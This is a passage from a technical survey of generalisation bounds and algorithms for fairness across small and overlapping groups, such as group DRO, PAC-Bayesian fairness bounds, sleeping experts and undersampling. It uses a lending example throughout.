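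The correction adds a constant to each group's training loss, so it changes which group counts as the worst but not how training reduces any one group's loss. With C = 2, the constant is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.04 for a group of 3,000. If both groups have the same training loss, the smaller one has the higher total, and training concentrates on it until its loss is 0.23 below the other's. Without regularisation the correction would be useless, because every model that fits the training data perfectly would have the same highest total.

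On Waterbirds, the correction reduced the highest test error from 15.4 to 9.5 per cent, but the overall error rose from 3.4 to 6.3 per cent. On CelebA, where the gaps differed less, the highest error fell only from 13.3 to 12.2 per cent. Setting C = 4 overcompensated on Waterbirds, improving results for the small groups but worsening them for the large ones.

The results support the direction of the correction better than its exact form. The largest group in Waterbirds has at most 4,739 images, 85 times as many as the smallest, so if gaps scaled exactly as 1/sqrt(n_g), they would differ by a factor of at most 9.2. The observed factor was about 15. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one pair of groups in one model. The large group is probably also the easier one, which could explain the higher factor, because gaps shrink faster than 1/sqrt(n) when errors are close to zero.

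Setting weights by group size in advance was less reliable. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks on batches that drew on every group equally. After tuning each method, the highest test errors were:

| Data | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.3% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| CelebA | 52.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| MultiNLI | 33.6% | 35.2% | 22.3% |

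Equal sampling did nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds but slightly worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI. The smallest group is not always the hardest, and group DRO sets group weights based on the observed losses.

Tuning requires additional data. The researchers chose C, the penalty and the stopping point to minimise the highest group error on a separate validation set. A developer with only 56 examples of a group would have to hold some of them out of training for this purpose, or choose these settings using very noisy error estimates.

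### Margins set by subgroup size

Because the VC dimension gives no useful bounds for networks, later work uses measures of flexibility that depend on the trained model or the training method. One candidate is the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. If the margin is wide, small changes to the network would not change the prediction. Bounds based on margins can therefore be finite even when the class of networks can fit every labelling.

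Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to equalised odds in *FIFA*. They trained small image networks on CelebA and found that the gap between training and test data was more than ten times larger for violations of equalised odds than for classification error. A network that fits its training data perfectly also satisfies equalised odds on that data, so a fairness constraint, like the minimax objective, has little left to correct.

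Their theorem concerns a classifier that makes no mistakes in training. It bounds a sum of two quantities: the average of the error rates for the two outcomes, and α times the violation of equalised odds, where α expresses how much the developer cares about fairness. With high probability and up to constants, the sum is at most

Σ_y (1/γ_y) · sqrt(F/n_y) + α · Σ_(y,g) (1/γ_(y,g)) · sqrt(F/n_(y,g)).

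Here F measures the complexity of the class, n_y is the number of examples with outcome y, and γ_y is the smallest margin among them. n_(y,g) and γ_(y,g) are the same quantities for the members of group g with that outcome. A group with few examples of an outcome contributes a large term, but a wider margin on those examples can offset this.

Margins are in limited supply, however. Moving the boundary away from one outcome brings it closer to the other. Deng and colleagues therefore calculate the best division. If γ_0 + γ_1 is fixed and each outcome uses a single margin for both its groups, the bound is smallest when γ_y is proportional to ñ_y^(−1/4). The adjusted sample size ñ_y satisfies

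1/sqrt(ñ_y) = 1/sqrt(n_y) + α · Σ_g 1/sqrt(n_(y,g)).

Suppose a lender has 10,000 repayers, split evenly between two groups, and 10,000 defaulters, 9,900 from one group and 100 from the other. With α = 1, the adjusted size is 682 for the repayers and 69 for the defaulters, so the defaulters' margin should be 1.8 times as wide as the repayers'. With α = 0, which ignores fairness, the two margins would be the same.

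During training, the method subtracts the required margin from the score of the correct label, so the network has to score that label above the others by at least that margin. Within each outcome, the method adds an extra margin for the smaller group, which the developer tunes. The lender needs to know applicants' groups only during training.

Deng and colleagues combined these margins with an existing fair-learning algorithm and found that fairness generalised significantly better on several real data sets. The theorem does not give a percentage to compare with the observed gaps, because it omits constants and does not specify F. It is useful in practice for identifying which cells need the widest margins.

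### Information about the training sample

Mutual information is a second replacement for the VC dimension. It measures how much information the trained model contains about the sample, and it is zero if the algorithm ignores the data and large if the model memorises them. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the algorithm and the population, so for the same model class, an algorithm whose output depends less on the sample gets a narrower bound.

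*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* applies this measure to demographic parity. The bounded quantity is the average amount, over random samples, by which the difference between two groups' approval rates is larger in the population than in training. In the simplest version of the theorem, with group counts n_0 and n_1, this is at most

( 1/(n_0 + 2) + 1/(n_1 + 2) ) · sqrt( n·I/2 ),

where I is the mutual information between the model and the applicants' files and groups. Recorded outcomes do not enter, since demographic parity does not depend on who repays. For equalised odds, the smallest cell of group and outcome replaces the two group counts.

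The bracket is the group-imbalance term, and it makes the bound large when one group is small. If the lender compares group C with everyone else, the bound is 1.14 · sqrt(I). It falls below 100 points only if the model contains less than 0.77 units of information about all 105,200 records combined, which is roughly one yes-or-no answer. With two equal groups and the same total number of records, the limit would be about 13,000 units.

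For a rare group of mass p, this bound is proportional to 1/(p · sqrt(n)), the slower rate that comes from dividing a weighted guarantee by the group mass. For a fixed I, adding records from the large group widens the bound.

The version the researchers tested is easier to calculate. It starts from n pairs of records, and a coin toss decides which record of each pair goes into training, much as in the ghost-sample proof. The bound depends on how much one can learn about the tosses from the difference between the model's fairness losses on the chosen and unchosen records. The researchers trained neural networks on COMPAS and on census data, with 1,050 runs per plotted point. The bounds were always above the observed gaps and rose and fell with them. Some fairness methods had twice the gap of ordinary training, which shows that training for fairness can itself cause overfitting.

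A further experiment drew half of each training batch from each group. With 2,500 training records from COMPAS and gender as the attribute, this reduced one method's parity violation on test data from 9.8 to 0.8 points and another's from 2.6 to 0.3. A third method improved only from 13.6 to 12.6 points. These results support the theory only weakly, although the researchers cite them as evidence for it. Balancing batches leaves n_0 and n_1, and therefore the imbalance term, unchanged. A remedy for overfitting should also help most when data are scarce, but the first method's violation fell by a factor of 12 with 2,500 records and only 1.7 with 250. Balanced batches may instead help the network minimise its fairness penalty more effectively.

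Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, cover developers who update a model repeatedly and choose among its versions. If each update reveals a limited amount of new information about the sample, the amounts add up to a total κ. The average absolute difference between the parity violation in the sample and in the population is then at most

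(1/p_0 + 1/p_1) · sqrt( (κ + ln 2) / (2n) ),

where p_0 and p_1 are the group masses. The sample violation here uses the true masses to calculate each group's rate. For the lender's group C the bound is 96 points even if κ is zero, so that the model reveals nothing about the data. For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 10 points on the same 200 people.

Zamani and colleagues argue that the dependence on group mass p is genuine, because estimates for rare groups have a larger range and variance. This is true, but it does not justify the 1/p² in their sample-size formula. The proof uses only the range of the estimate, which grows like 1/p, while the standard deviation grows only like 1/sqrt(p). They illustrate their fairness bounds with synthetic distributions and do not test them on trained models.

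### Bounds that training can minimise

PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to randomised models. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution π over the classifiers. Training then produces another distribution, ρ. The price of flexibility is the divergence

KL = average over h drawn from ρ of ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ),

which is small if training changes the distribution only a little. If ρ puts all its weight on one classifier, KL equals ln(1/π(h)), the term that replaced ln|H| when the developer divided δ unequally among a finite class.

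Bastian and colleagues bound the difference between two groups' average losses, which includes differences in group error and violations of demographic parity. They apply the theory to each group separately, using only that group's examples. In the simpler of the two versions they discuss, the margin for group i is

sqrt( ( KL + ln(4 · sqrt(n_i)/δ) ) / (2n_i) ),

and the margin for the difference is the sum of the two groups' margins. With KL = 5 and δ = 0.05, group C's 200 examples give a margin of 17.3 points and group A's 100,000 give 0.9. The VC formula gave C a margin of 145 points for a class with d = 10. Their main theorem uses a sharper inequality that narrows the margin further when a rate is near 0 or 100 per cent. The same margins would serve minimax learning: the highest of the groups' upper limits bounds the highest true group error, once δ is divided among the groups.

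A fairness guarantee for a randomised model can be misleading, because the model can meet it even when each of its classifiers is unfair. Bastian and colleagues give the example of two classifiers, one that approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, and one that does the reverse. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives both groups an approval rate of 50 per cent, but whichever classifier the lender applies is as unfair as possible.

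They therefore extend the bound to weighted votes. The vote's error is at most twice the randomised model's, but bounding the difference between groups also requires a lower limit. How tight both limits are depends on how evenly the voting weights can split. Suppose the most even split possible is 90 to 10. Then classifiers holding at least 90 per cent of the weight are wrong whenever the vote is wrong, and classifiers holding at most 10 per cent are wrong whenever it is right. If the randomised model errs on 30 per cent of a group, the vote errs on between 22 and 33 per cent. If the weights could split evenly, the range would be 0 to 60 per cent.

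The developer can calculate all these quantities from the sample, so training can minimise the bound itself. The algorithm minimises a weighted sum of the bounds on overall error and unfairness. Bastian and colleagues tested it on votes of very simple classifiers, each comparing one feature with a threshold, but not on neural networks. The table shows violations of demographic parity in percentage points, averaged over five runs. Group sizes are approximate.

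| Data and attribute | Smaller group in training | Guaranteed limit | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 12,900 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Census income, race | 5,500 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| COMPAS, race | 1,700 | 27.1 | 17.0 |
| COMPAS, gender | 840 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| German credit, gender | 250 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| German credit, age | 120 | 19.2 | 3.9 |
| Medical survey, gender | 6,100 | 39.8 | 4.5 |
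| Medical survey, race | 4,600 | 38.9 | 6.3 |

These limits are much closer to the test results than any VC bound could be. In the census data, where the smaller group has thousands of members, the limits and test results differ by less than 3 points. In the German credit data, they differ by 7 points when the smaller group has 250 people and by 15 points when it has 120. The test result for age is uncertain because each test set contains only about 30 borrowers from the smaller group.

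Factors other than group size can also make a limit loose. In the medical survey, the groups are large and almost balanced for gender, yet the limits exceed the test results by more than 30 points. Bastian and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of optimising the vote with 41 features. The limits were far lower for a randomised model on the same data.

The German credit results look better than they are. About 70 per cent of the borrowers in that data set are good risks, so approving everyone would give an error of about 30 per cent and no difference in approval rates between groups. The trained vote had an error of 29.4 per cent and probably approved almost everyone, which makes a low parity violation easy to achieve and to guarantee, even for a group of 120.

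## Guarantees for many overlapping groups (since 2021)

Minimax learning can raise the error on large groups to reduce it on a small one. The lender's alternative classifier, for example, has a lower error on group C than the original but higher errors on A and B. The lender can avoid this trade-off if it may use different classifiers for different groups. Using the original classifier for A and B and the alternative for C gives errors of 8, 12 and 22 per cent. No classifier in H does better on any of the three groups.

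The goal of multi-group learning is a single predictor that does nearly as well on every group as the best classifier in H for that group. The predictor may lie outside H, as the lender's combination does. It also requires an applicant's group memberships at prediction time, whereas minimax training requires group memberships only for the sample.

Separate classifiers are enough when groups do not overlap. Overlapping groups are harder because the best classifiers for young people, for Samoan borrowers and for women may disagree about a young Samoan woman. A solution always exists in principle, because predicting the likelier outcome for every file gives the lowest possible error in every group at once. But the lender has to estimate which outcome is likelier from a sample.

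Let t_g be the amount by which the predictor's error on group g may exceed that of the best classifier in H for g. This margin can be narrow for a large group even if it is wide for a small one. But the worst-group guarantee depends on the largest margin, which usually belongs to the smallest group. The best classifier in H for any group does at least as well on that group as the minimax model, so the predictor's highest group error is at most the minimax error plus the largest t_g.

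### The definition and its mass threshold

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, defined the goal formally for a finite collection G of groups. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor f must satisfy

ε′_g(f) ≤ min over h in H of ε′_g(h) + t

for every group g in G whose mass is at least γ. The errors are conditional, so t means the same for a group of mass 1 per cent as for one of 50 per cent. The sample size that an algorithm needs may grow only polynomially in 1/t, 1/δ, 1/γ and the logarithms of |H| and |G|.

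Groups with a mass below γ have no guarantee. If the lender sets γ to 1 per cent, the predictor may be wrong about every member of group C, because C's mass is 0.19 per cent. A single t for all groups requires some threshold, because a sample of any size can contain no members of a sufficiently rare group.

The guarantee also depends on how the set of groups G and the set of classifiers H are chosen. Rothblum and Yona warn that a developer who wanted to discriminate could delete the features that identify a group, or fill H with classifiers that all perform badly on that group.

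The goal is impossible under some measures of loss, such as the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose a loan applicant is equally likely to repay or default. In a group with few defaulters, each wrongly approved defaulter adds a lot to the false positive rate, so it is better to reject the applicant. In a group with few repayers, it is better to approve. If the applicant belongs to both groups, no prediction is best for both.

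Rothblum and Yona show that the goal is always achievable when the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's features and chance of each outcome. The error rate and calibration both meet this condition. Rothblum and Yona also prove that the condition is necessary for losses with a unique best prediction for each person taken alone. If the best prediction depended on the rest of the population, G could contain each person as a separate group, together with the whole population. The best predictions for the individuals would then not be the best for the population.

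Their algorithm estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and then predicts the more likely outcome. With exact estimates, these predictions would do at least as well as every h on every g. The algorithm therefore looks for estimates that pass a test for each pair (g, h), in which its predictions are compared with those of h on sampled members of g. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, put the required sample size on the order of 1/(t⁸δ⁴γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a group of mass 1 per cent, with t and δ both at 0.05, that is about 4 × 10¹⁷ records.

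### One bound for every classifier and every group

Tosh and Hsu looked for algorithms that need far less data. They began with the generalisation gap. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H and every g in G satisfy

|ε_g(h) − ε′_g(h)| ≤ 9 · sqrt(D/n_g), where D = 2 ln( m_H(2n) · m_G(2n) ) + ln(8/δ).

Here m_H and m_G are the growth functions of H and G. If both classes have a VC dimension of at most d, the bound is of the order of

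**sqrt( (d ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n_g ).**

This is a conditional guarantee, and its width depends on the group's own sample size, even if G is infinite.

The proof follows the proof of the similar bound in *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification*, but reduces the constant under the square root from 1,000 to 81. With d = 3, δ = 0.05 and a sample of 10,000, a group now needs about 9,500 members before the bound falls below 100 points. This is a quarter of the earlier figure, but still almost the whole sample.

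Theorem 1 covers only the classifiers in H, and the predictor usually lies outside H, so the theorem does not solve the multi-group problem on its own. Tosh and Hsu gave two ways to build a predictor and control its error.

### Prepend

Prepend builds a decision list, a series of rules of the form "for members of g, use h". The first rule in the list whose group contains the applicant determines the prediction.

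1. Start with the classifier that has the lowest overall error in the sample, and use it for everyone.
2. For every group g and every h in H, calculate how much lower the error of h is on g's sampled members than that of the current list. Subtract a tolerance, which is larger for smaller groups.
3. If the largest result is zero or more, put the rule for that g and h at the front of the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

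For the lender, Prepend starts with the original classifier. The alternative is 13 points better on group C, which exceeds the tolerance of 5 points, so the algorithm adds the rule "for members of C, use the alternative" and stops.

When groups overlap, a new rule for one group can raise another group's error, which a later round may have to correct. The process still ends, because every new rule lowers the overall sample error by at least its group's share of the sample times that group's tolerance. If every group makes up at least 1 per cent of the sample and has a tolerance of 5 percentage points, each rule lowers the overall error by at least 0.05 points. Starting from an overall error of 10 per cent, Prepend adds at most 200 rules.

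The length of the list determines how well it generalises. There are at most |H|^(T+1) · |G|^T lists with T rules, so the logarithm of their number grows in proportion to T. A tolerance of t allows about 1/(γt) rules, and the generalisation gap of such a list on group g is of the order of

sqrt( ln(|H||G|/δ) / (γ · t · n_g) ).

A smaller tolerance makes the list longer and the gap wider. The best compromise makes the two equal, which gives a cube root:

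t_g of the order of ( ln(|H||G|/δ) / (γ · n_g) )^(1/3).

The threshold γ appears in every group's margin, so under Prepend, lowering γ to protect smaller groups weakens the guarantee for large ones. A cut from 1 to 0.1 per cent makes all the margins about twice as wide. The exception is when there are few groups. A later rule for a group overrides an earlier one, so the list of rules never needs more than |G| entries, and the margin becomes sqrt(|G| · ln(|H||G|)/n_g), up to constants, whatever the value of γ.

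Tosh and Hsu prove that no one-time ranking of the rules based only on group masses and group errors works in general. This excludes simpler methods such as putting the smallest group first. They construct two populations with the same group masses and errors but different overlaps between groups. Any decision list is at least 12.5 points worse than the best classifier on some group in one of the two populations.

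### Sleeping experts

Their other method removes γ from the margins of the larger groups. It comes from online learning, where a learner makes predictions one at a time and finds out after each whether it was right. Avrim Blum and Thodoris Lykouris had already used it for fairness in that setting. Each pair (h, g) counts as an "expert", which is "awake" when the applicant belongs to g and "asleep" otherwise. An awake expert predicts whatever h predicts.

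1. Take the sampled people one by one. For each person, predict by drawing one of the awake experts at random according to their current weights.
2. Look at the recorded outcome. Raise the weights of awake experts that did better than the weighted average and lower those of experts that did worse.
3. Store the weights from every round. For a new applicant, pick one round at random and draw an awake expert according to the weights of that round.

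Over the rounds in which a given expert was awake, the learner's total number of mistakes exceeds that expert's by at most the order of sqrt(n_g · ln(|H||G|)). Dividing by n_g gives the excess error on the group. The stored weights depend only on people who came earlier, so each new person is a fresh test of them. The proof therefore needs no uniform bound over all the complicated predictors that the method could produce. With probability at least 1 − δ, the conditional error on every group exceeds that of the best h in H by at most the order of

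**sqrt( ln(|H||G|/δ) / n_g ).**

With 1,000 groups, 24,000 classifiers and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 20. The table gives the margins in percentage points for a sample of 800,000, ignoring constants.

| Group mass | Expected members | Sleeping experts | Prepend, γ = 1% | Prepend, γ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 0.7 | 17 | 37 |
| 10% | 80,000 | 1.6 | 29 | 63 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 5.0 | 63 | over 100 |
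| 0.1% | 800 | 15.8 | no guarantee | over 100 |

Adding the rarest group to G hardly affects the first column of margins, since it changes only the logarithm.

To bring the margin down to t for every group of mass γ or more, the sleeping-experts method needs a sample of the order of

n = ln(|G||H|/δ) / (γt²).

For γ = 1 per cent, t = 0.05 and a logarithm of 20, this is 800,000 records, of which about 8,000 belong to a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data. By the same formula, a guarantee for only one group would require about 5,200 members, so covering a thousand groups at once raises the requirement by about half. Prepend needs on the order of ln(|G||H|/δ)/(γ²t³) records, or 1.6 billion for the same values.

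These figures leave out large constants. With the constants in Tosh and Hsu's theorem, a group needs about 59 million members for a margin of 5 points, so a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population requires 5.9 billion records.

The method also has practical drawbacks. Its predictions are random, and it has to store and update a weight for every pair, or 24 million weights in the example. It cannot run directly on an infinite H, but the developer can use half of the data to train one classifier for each group, then run the method on the other half with only those classifiers. The number of groups must still be finite.

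### Groups with a perfect classifier

If H contains a perfect classifier for each group, the margins shrink much faster, and the sleeping-experts method reaches an error of the order of ln(|H||G|)/n_g. This assumption, called group-realisability, is weaker than assuming that one classifier is perfect for everybody, because the perfect classifiers may differ from group to group.

Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, extended this to infinite collections of groups. They consider all rules that agree, within each group, with some classifier in H, and choose any such rule that makes no mistakes in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, its weighted error on every group is at most

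(4/n) · ( ln s(2n, d_G) + ln s(2n, d_H) + ln(4/δ) ),

where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of G and H, and s(2n, d) is the Sauer-Shelah sum for 2n points.

The bound on the weighted error is proportional to 1/n, so dividing it by the group mass p gives a bound on the group's conditional error proportional to 1/(pn), or one over the group's expected sample size. Such a division usually makes the bound for a small group much too wide, but it does not here. For n = 800,000, two VC dimensions of 3 and δ = 0.05, the weighted bound is 0.043 percentage points, including all constants. A group of mass 1 per cent therefore has a conditional error of at most 4.3 per cent.

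The class of permitted rules can be extremely flexible. If each applicant is a separate group and H contains only "approve everyone" and "reject everyone", every possible rule is permitted, and the class has infinite VC dimension. The proof still works because it measures errors in one group at a time, and within a group each permitted rule behaves like a member of H.

Finding such a rule is computationally hard, even when there are few groups and it is easy to find a classifier in H that fits any given data. Ardeshir and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier for each group and combining them with sleeping experts, which is efficient if there are not too many groups. The assumption is unrealistic in lending, where two applicants with the same file may well have different outcomes.

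### The price of serving all groups at once

The bound of Ardeshir and colleagues contains a factor of ln n that the best methods for a single group avoid. In March 2026, Bergam, Deng and Hsu tried to remove it in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*. A one-inclusion graph has a point for every possible labelling of n people and a line between any two labellings that differ on just one person. If a learner is given every label except one, either the given labels determine the missing one or two labellings are still possible, and a line joins them. A prediction strategy chooses one end of every line. For a single group and a class of VC dimension d, some strategy makes at most d mistakes when each of the n people's labels is hidden in turn, so its error is at most d/n.

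The March paper's upper bounds depend on a lemma that extends this to all groups at once. In October, *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) proved a result that contradicts the lemma, so the bounds no longer have a valid proof. The setting is "transductive", meaning an adversary chooses the n people and their outcomes, then hides one person's outcome at random.

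One example in the paper has 19,900 people and 200 overlapping groups of 199, each containing 1 per cent of the people. For any group on its own, some strategy gets at most one of the 199 members wrong. But any strategy that has to serve all the groups will, for some outcomes, get at least half of some group wrong on average. The paper measures weighted error, which counts mistakes as a share of all n people. Measured as a share of the group's own members (conditional error), the error on that group rises from at most 0.5 per cent to at least 50 per cent. In general, the penalty can grow in proportion to the number of groups, up to about the square root of n.

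An ordinary sample is much less harmful, because an adversary can choose the population but not the people drawn from it. Bergam and colleagues prove that, under group-realisability, the weighted error on any group is at most about ln² n times what is achievable for that group alone, however many groups there are. The same factor applies to conditional error, because the group mass cancels.

A guarantee that covers all groups at once must include a factor of at least ln n. Suppose a population consists of 1,000 equally common types of applicant, each type is a group, and one type's outcome gives no information about any other's. A sample of about 3,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of containing a given type, but it takes about 9,900 people to have the same chance of containing all 1,000. The learner can only guess for any type the sample misses. For 800,000 records, the lower limit, ln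 n, is about 14 and the upper limit, ln² n, is about 185, so the range for the true penalty is wide. Bergam and colleagues used commercial AI tools to find the proofs of both limits.

### Fast rates without perfect classifiers

*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, October 2026) gives a condition on a single group under which the excess error on that group shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g, even without a perfect classifier. The condition holds, for example, if some classifier in H predicts the more likely outcome for every member of the group and no member's chance of repaying is too close to 50 per cent.

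The predictor is again a mixture of sleeping experts, with a more careful rule for updating the weights. The developer does not need to know which groups satisfy the condition. Groups that satisfy it get the fast rate even if others do not, and the others keep the square-root rate. With the sample of 800,000 and a logarithm of 20, the margin for the error within a group of mass 1 per cent that satisfies the condition falls from 5 percentage points to 0.25, ignoring constants.

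Lending data will seldom satisfy the condition exactly, since most lenders have some borderline applicants. Sun and colleagues also prove intermediate rates for weaker versions of the condition, but they show that one natural weakening fails. If the best classifier clearly beats its rivals only on the group as a whole, the slow rate may be unavoidable. It has to beat them clearly in every part of the group whose members belong to the same other groups.

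They also show that the factor sqrt(ln|G|) in the slow rate cannot be improved in general. This factor grows slowly, so going from a thousand groups to a million raises the logarithm in the example from 20 to 27 and widens the margins by only 16 per cent. Training a separate classifier for every combination of memberships would avoid conflicts between overlapping groups, but Sun and colleagues prove that this does badly when there are many groups, because it divides the sample into too many parts.

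### Learning without listing every group

Neither version of the sleeping-experts method can handle collections of groups that are too large to list. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, also published in October, replaces the list with an "oracle", a subroutine that finds the best-fitting pair of a group and a classifier for any weighted data. The algorithm is a game, much like MinimaxFair. In each round, one player uses the oracle to look for a pair (g, h) that beats the predictor on the people seen so far, and the learner adjusts its predictions so that the pair gains nothing on average. The sample size is of the order of

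(d_G + d_H + ln(1/δ)) / t²,

apart from logarithms. Okoroafor proves that no learner can do with substantially less, even with unlimited computing power, provided that G and H meet some mild conditions.

Here t limits the weighted excess error, so the result is much weaker for small groups than it looks. For a group of mass 1 per cent, the weighted excess cannot exceed 1 point, so a guarantee of 5 points rules nothing out. To limit the conditional excess to 5 points, the developer has to set a weighted limit of 0.05 points. This multiplies the sample size by 10,000, from 8,000 records to 80 million if the numerator is 20. The sleeping-experts formula gave 800,000 for the same group. Okoroafor notes that the guarantee does not adapt to the size of each group.

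The oracle is also a strong assumption. Even if it is easy to find the best group and the best classifier separately, finding the best pair can be computationally intractable.

Both problems shrink if each applicant belongs to a limited number of groups and the developer can list them. An oracle for H alone is then enough, and the sample size for a conditional guarantee is again proportional to 1/(γt²). Intersectional groups satisfy this condition. For example, if a lender records five attributes and forms groups by fixing some of them and ignoring the rest, every applicant belongs to 2⁵ = 32 groups. With a numerator of 20, a group of mass 1 per cent again needs about 800,000 records, and one as rare as the lender's group C needs about 4.2 million.

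## Whether data from larger groups can make up for a small one (since 2022)

In the per-group bounds, the lender's 105,000 records from groups A and B do not narrow the margin for group C. This could be a weakness of the proofs, which treat each group separately, or a limit that applies to every learning algorithm. Which it is depends on how the groups are related.

### A small group with files of its own

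Suppose that nobody in A or B has a file like those in C, and that H can shatter d types of file found only in C without changing the predictions for anyone else. The outcomes in A and B then carry no information about the right predictions for C. A learner with only C's records could invent records for A and B and predict no worse for C than if it had the real ones.

Anthony and Bartlett's lower bound of sqrt(d/(320n)) therefore applies to the error on C, with n replaced by n_min, the sample size of the smallest group. For d = 10 and n_min = 200, the bound is 1.25 percentage points, and no number of extra records from A would reduce it.

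The argument needs a class that can treat C's files separately from everyone else's. Straight lines cannot do this, because a line that A's records fix in place also divides C's applicants. For such classes, A's records may help with C. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, worked out how much. They call ρ a transfer exponent if every classifier h in H satisfies

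(excess error of h on the small group)^ρ ≤ constant · (excess error of h on the large group),

where the excess error is the amount by which h's error exceeds that of the best classifier in H for the group. If ρ is 1, a classifier that is almost optimal for the large group is almost optimal for the small one too. Larger values of ρ mean a weaker connection.

Suppose that in both groups everyone above a certain income repays and nobody else does. If the lender sets its threshold slightly above that income, its error on a group is the share of members whose incomes lie between the two. When both groups have plenty of applicants near the true threshold, both errors grow in proportion to the gap, and ρ is 1. If A's applicants become steadily rarer towards the true threshold but C's do not, A's error grows only with the square of the gap, and ρ is 2. A classifier with an excess error of 0.01 per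 cent on A could then have an excess error of about 1 per cent on C.

Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that when outcomes are noisy, no algorithm can guarantee an excess error on the small group below the order of

min{ (d/n_maj)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/n_min)^(1/2) },

where n_maj is the sample size of the large group. If the groups have no useful connection, ρ is infinite and only the second term matters, which is the rate from the simple argument above. For d = 10, A's 100,000 records are worth as much as 1,000 records from C if ρ is 2, and 215 if ρ is 3. If ρ is 4 they are worth 100, so C's own 200 records are the better sample.

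The lender could therefore get within a constant factor of the best possible error by using only the better of the two samples. But it does not know ρ, so it cannot tell which sample is better. Testing both trained classifiers on held-out records from C reintroduces an error of order 1/sqrt(n_min), which may be much larger than the best possible error. Hanneke and Kpotufe's algorithm instead considers all classifiers whose error on C's sample is close to the lowest, and chooses the one that makes the fewest mistakes on A's sample. It achieves the best possible rate for any ρ, up to logarithmic factors.

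### When only smoothness connects the groups

In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) allow any classifier and assume only that the chance of repayment changes gradually with the file. Each file is a single number between 0 and 1, and a change of 0.1 in it can alter the chance of repayment by at most 10 percentage points. The same file implies the same chance of repayment in both groups, but some files may be common in one group and rare in the other. They measure error in a test population with equal numbers from both groups, and this error is always at least half the higher of the two groups' error rates.

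How much the majority's records can help depends on the overlap τ between the two groups' files. It is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the groups assign to any one set of files. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if the groups have no files in common. For every algorithm, there is a population with at least this overlap in which the average excess error is at least

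1 / ( 200 · ((2 − τ)·n_min + τ·n_maj)^(1/3) ).

When the groups do not overlap, the lower bound is of the order of n_min^(−1/3), however large the majority is. Halving the bound requires eight times as many minority examples.

A simple method reaches this rate. It keeps all the minority's records and an equal number from the majority, chosen at random, and discards the rest. Then it divides the range of files into K bins and predicts the more common outcome in each. The average excess error is at most of the order of

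sqrt(K/n_min) + 1/K.

The first term grows with K because each bin contains fewer records. The second shrinks because records in a narrower bin are more alike. Both terms equal n_min^(−1/3) when K is n_min^(1/3). For group C, that means using six bins and keeping 400 records, so the lender would throw away 99.6 per cent of its data.

"Optimal" in the title refers to this rate, in the worst population and up to a constant factor. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For C's 200 records and no overlap, the lower bound is only 0.07 percentage points, so it shows how the error shrinks but is little help in estimating its size.

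Chatterji and colleagues consider high overlap unlikely in real data, but in their formula even a little overlap affects the bound when the majority is large. With τ at 10 per cent, the lender's lower bound falls to a third of its value when τ is zero. But a lower bound does not guarantee that any algorithm can achieve it, and in the worst case none can. Suppose that 10 per cent of C's members have files like those in A and B, and the other 90 per cent have files that nobody else has. Records from A and B can improve predictions for the 10 per cent. For the rest, the lender still depends on about 180 records from C. The benefit of the extra data therefore depends on what share of the small group has files that are also common in the large one. This share can only fall as the lender adds features to the files, because the groups may differ on each new feature.

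More applications from C without known outcomes would not help either. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) already proved lower bounds for a similar setting, and these bounds hold even if the learner knows exactly how files are distributed in both groups.

Chatterji and colleagues also studied label shift, in which the rare group consists of everyone with the rarer outcome. Suppose defaulters are rare and the lender knows exactly how repayers' files are distributed. To predict well for a balanced test population, the lender must also know whether a given file is more common among defaulters or repayers, and it can learn that only from defaulters' records. The lower bound here is 1/(600 · n_min^(1/3)), which does not depend on n_maj or the overlap.

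### Why discarding data often costs so little

Undersampling also does surprisingly well with large neural networks. The table shows the worst group's accuracy in per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, from experiments by Idrissi and colleagues that Chatterji and colleagues cite. In the CivilComments dataset, a network has to classify online comments as toxic or harmless.

| Data | Best other method | Undersampling |
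|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
| Waterbirds | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 89.1 ± 1.1 |
| CivilComments | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| MultiNLI | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 68.9 ± 0.8 |

Cutting every group to the size of the smallest (undersampling) discarded 97 per cent of CelebA's training data, but worst-group accuracy was about as good as with group DRO, which used all of it. The exception is MultiNLI, where undersampling removed about 96 per cent of the data and lowered worst-group accuracy by nine points, so the majority's examples must have contained something useful for the worst group.

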